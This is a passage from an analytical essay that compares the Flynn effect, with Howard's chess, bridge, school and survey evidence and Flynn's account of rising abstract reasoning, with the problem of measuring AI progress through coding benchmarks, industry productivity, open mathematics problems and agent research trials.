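If general intelligence had caused the change in chess, other demanding games should have changed too, so Howard's 2001 study also looked at bridge and go. The pattern there was much weaker. The median age of winners of a world bridge championship fell after the 1960s but rose again in the 1990s. Winners of the major Japanese go titles became younger between the 1960s and 1970s and then somewhat older.

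Bridge did produce more prodigies. The youngest American life master was 23 in 1939 and just 10 in 1994. But players earn the title by collecting points they can never lose, so a child who enters more tournaments can earn it sooner. In go, established professionals vote on who may join them, which could keep young talent out. Howard thought a cause specific to chess was unlikely because trends in other games partly resembled the trend in chess. The results are too mixed to support his conclusion, although the way each game is organised may have hidden a common trend.

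His figures from schools and science have similar problems. The share of American schoolchildren classed as having an intellectual disability fell from 2.2% in 1976–77 to 1.3% about twenty years later. Over the same period, the share classed as learning disabled grew to about 6%, or about half of all children in special education. Relabelling could explain the whole decline if schools moved about 40% of the first group into the second, which had a more palatable name.

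The number of patents granted in the United States rose from 48,871 in 1963 to 121,697 in 1996, contrary to Flynn's impression from France and the Netherlands. Scientists also published far more articles, but the number of authors grew even faster, so articles per author fell from 0.97 in 1955 to 0.77 in 1997. These publication trends need not reflect a change in ability, because pressure to publish and a larger number of scientists can explain the rise in articles, and larger teams can explain the fall in articles per author.

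Howard also surveyed 306 secondary teachers in and around Sydney, whom he reached through school principals. All had started work by 1979, and he asked them how pupils had changed over the following twenty years.

| Pupils' characteristic | Increased | About the same | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | 10% | 74% | 16% |
| Reading and writing | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| General knowledge | 38% | 27% | 35% |
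| Ability to do school work | 15% | 41% | 44% |
| Practical ability | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Motivation | 9% | 25% | 65% |

Most teachers saw no rise in general intelligence, as Flynn had supposed. At the usual rate, IQ scores would have risen by about 6 points in that time, which is small compared with the differences between children in one classroom. Teachers also had to rely on memory, and most thought pupils had become less motivated, which could have made them seem less able. Only 68 of the 198 schools returned questionnaires. The survey makes a dramatic improvement unlikely but cannot exclude a modest one.

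Howard concluded that most of his indicators were consistent with rising *g*, but accepted that each could have had other causes. Agreement between the indicators is persuasive only if those other causes are unrelated to one another. In his data, more participants and better access to information could have raised both the standard of chess and the output of science.

### Flynn's narrower answer

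Flynn came to think it was a mistake to ask whether people had become more intelligent, because the question implies that all mental skills must rise together or not at all. In his Cambridge lecture, he reported that American children gained 24 IQ points on the Wechsler test's Similarities subtest between the 1947 and 2002 norms, but only 4 on Vocabulary and 2 each on Arithmetic and Information. A young person would therefore do much better than a grandparent on a new abstract problem, but the two could discuss a novel as equals.

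School results fit this account. Between 1973 and 2000, American pupils in the fourth and eighth grades gained the equivalent of almost 7 IQ points on a national mathematics test, while those in the twelfth grade gained nothing. Flynn suggested that children had learned to calculate earlier without becoming better at mathematical reasoning, which they need for algebra and geometry. Reading showed a similar pattern, with pupils gaining about 4 points in the lower grades and almost none by the end of school.

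Everyday competence did not rise either. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn cites the Vineland scale, which rates how well children cope with daily life. Children tested later did no better than those tested in 1984 in communication or social skills, and they did worse in daily living. Some of the daily living questions were out of date, such as one about sewing, so that decline may not be real. The flat results in the other two areas still help to explain how people in 1900 could manage their lives well while doing badly on abstract questions.

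Flynn thought the new habits of mind had mattered a great deal. In a 2012 Scientific American interview, *The Flynn Effect*, he retold the psychologist Alexander Luria's conversations with Russian villagers in the 1920s. Luria told them that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that the North Pole always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The villagers answered that they had never been there and had seen only brown bears. They could reason well about things they knew, but would not reason from a premise they had not seen for themselves.

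Higher education and most professional work demand that kind of reasoning, and Flynn believed it had also improved moral argument. He and his brother once asked their father, who was mildly prejudiced, what he would think if he woke up black. Their father called it the dumbest thing they had ever said. Flynn thought someone today would see the question as a demand for consistency and try to answer it.

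This is a plausible reply to the objection that gains not in *g* are hollow, but the evidence for the benefits is much weaker than the evidence for the change in scores. The moral examples are anecdotes, and the spread of higher education is not independent evidence, because Flynn also names schooling as a cause of the new habits. He also granted that IQ gains had not stopped people from believing in astrology and flying saucers.

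He also changed his view of which skills had stood still after analysing adult scores. American adults had gained 17.4 IQ points in vocabulary since 1950, while children had gained about 4. The share of Americans with some higher education rose from 12% to over half in the same period, which probably explains part of the difference. A skill that looks flat in one age group can therefore have risen considerably in another.

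### Software benchmarks and software work

Programming is the closest AI equivalent, because it has both benchmarks and a large industry where the same skill should produce results. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a problem from a real open-source project and runs tests on its repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

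That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that repaired everything correctly could score as low as 84%, while one that had memorized the expected repairs could score higher. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found about 30% of its tasks faulty.

Faulty tasks make a model's improvement look smaller, and contamination makes it look larger. Suppose that 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject every honest solution, and that models improve from solving 60% of the sound tasks to solving 80%. The overall score rises from 42% to 56%, a gain of 14 points instead of the true 20. If the newer model has also memorised the accepted answers to half the faulty tasks, it scores 71%, and the apparent gain is 29 points. An audit reveals both faults, but it does not show how much each affected a particular model.

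Work in real companies avoids these faults. At one firm, authored pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) reached 2.09 times their baseline (He et al., 2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

These figures count different things. A pull request may correct one word or add a major feature, so twice as many pull requests may not mean twice as much useful work. At the upper estimate, coding activity rose to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases to 1.3 times theirs, so activity per release was about 2.2 times as high. The extra activity may have gone into better software, into testing and rewriting, or into code that nobody used.

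Output can also lag behind ability because programming is only one part of making software. In an invented example, a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting it approved. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77. The team can then produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if the coding took no time, it could produce only 56% more.

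The example shows how a large gain in coding can yield a small gain in releases, but not why activity rose so much more than releases did. A team making 30% more releases of the same kind needs only 30% more code, so some of the added code must have gone into larger releases or never reached users.

Total downloads are limited by the time people have for new software. If every developer's product improves, users may switch between products without downloading more overall. Flat downloads are therefore weak evidence that the tools did not improve, just as the absence of a renaissance was weak evidence against a small rise in *g*.

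A rise in output is not a direct measure of ability either. A firm can get more code by running more copies of the same model, much as chess gained stronger champions by attracting more players. To estimate how much the model itself had improved, researchers would have to give an older model to some teams and a newer one to similar teams, with the same budget and code review process, and compare the finished products.

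### Open problems in mathematics

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set uses such problems and is named after Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. A correct proof is a new result whatever the model practised on. Other mathematicians can check it step by step, and in some cases they can translate it into a formal language for a computer to verify.

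Before counting such a proof as a discovery, someone has to check whether the problem was already solved in an obscure paper. If it was, the model may have found or remembered that argument, which is useful but a different skill from discovering a proof. Someone also has to confirm that the proof answers the question the mathematician meant to ask, because a loosely worded problem can have a trivial solution.

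The number of attempts and their cost matter as much as the number of solutions. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. In a hundred attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. At an invented price of $50 an attempt, that would cost $5,000. If a laboratory solves more problems next year, it may have a better model or a larger budget. A fair comparison would give both years' models the same problems and the same amount of money, and would count the failures.

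The remaining problems also tend to get harder, because researchers usually solve the easier ones first, so ability can rise even when the number of solutions each year stays steady. Howard made a similar point about science, where later generations may face harder questions and need longer to reach the frontier of knowledge. A yearly count of solved problems therefore does not measure ability on a fixed scale, although each verified proof is still a real achievement.

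### Agents on unpublished research

AI research requires deciding which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, as well as finding correct answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

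The division between engineering and research resembles the one Flynn saw between calculation and mathematical reasoning. An evaluator who checked only whether the code ran would have recorded a success. The study judged whether the work answered the question, which is closer to what general research ability would require.

Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. If agents satisfied the original authors half the time, the authors would still reject both papers in one trial out of four. These authors understand the questions better than most reviewers, but they may also prefer their own approach. A larger trial could mix the agents' papers with papers by people who had the same question and the same time, and ask experts to judge them without knowing who wrote which. A single trial can show what agents lack, but measuring how fast they are improving would require repeating it with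 older models.

### Gains in unrelated fields

A better chess player or a new proof is evidence of a real gain in chess or mathematics, but evidence of a general gain has to come from fields that do not share the same training or tools. Gains across software, mathematics and the engineering side of AI research are weak evidence of this kind. Computers can check much of the work in all three, and developers train models heavily on such tasks, so the same investment could explain all the gains.

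Unrelated skills can rise together without a common ability. Scores on Similarities and Raven's matrices both rose steeply, but Flynn thought the tasks had almost nothing in common in practice. Similarities rewards classifying things, while Raven's rewards applying logic to abstract shapes, and modern life encouraged both habits in the same people.

Stronger evidence would come from improving one skill and checking whether another improves too. A rough version of this test began in 1991, when many American schools started teaching young children puzzles like Raven's in the hope of improving their mathematics. Between the 1989 and 2002 norms, scores on the Wechsler arithmetic subtest fell by about 1 IQ point. There was no sign that the puzzles had helped, though without a comparison group nobody can tell how scores would have changed otherwise. AI developers could include a comparison group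 by giving one of two identical models extra training in software alone, then asking experts who don't know which model is which to judge legal contracts and lesson plans written by both.
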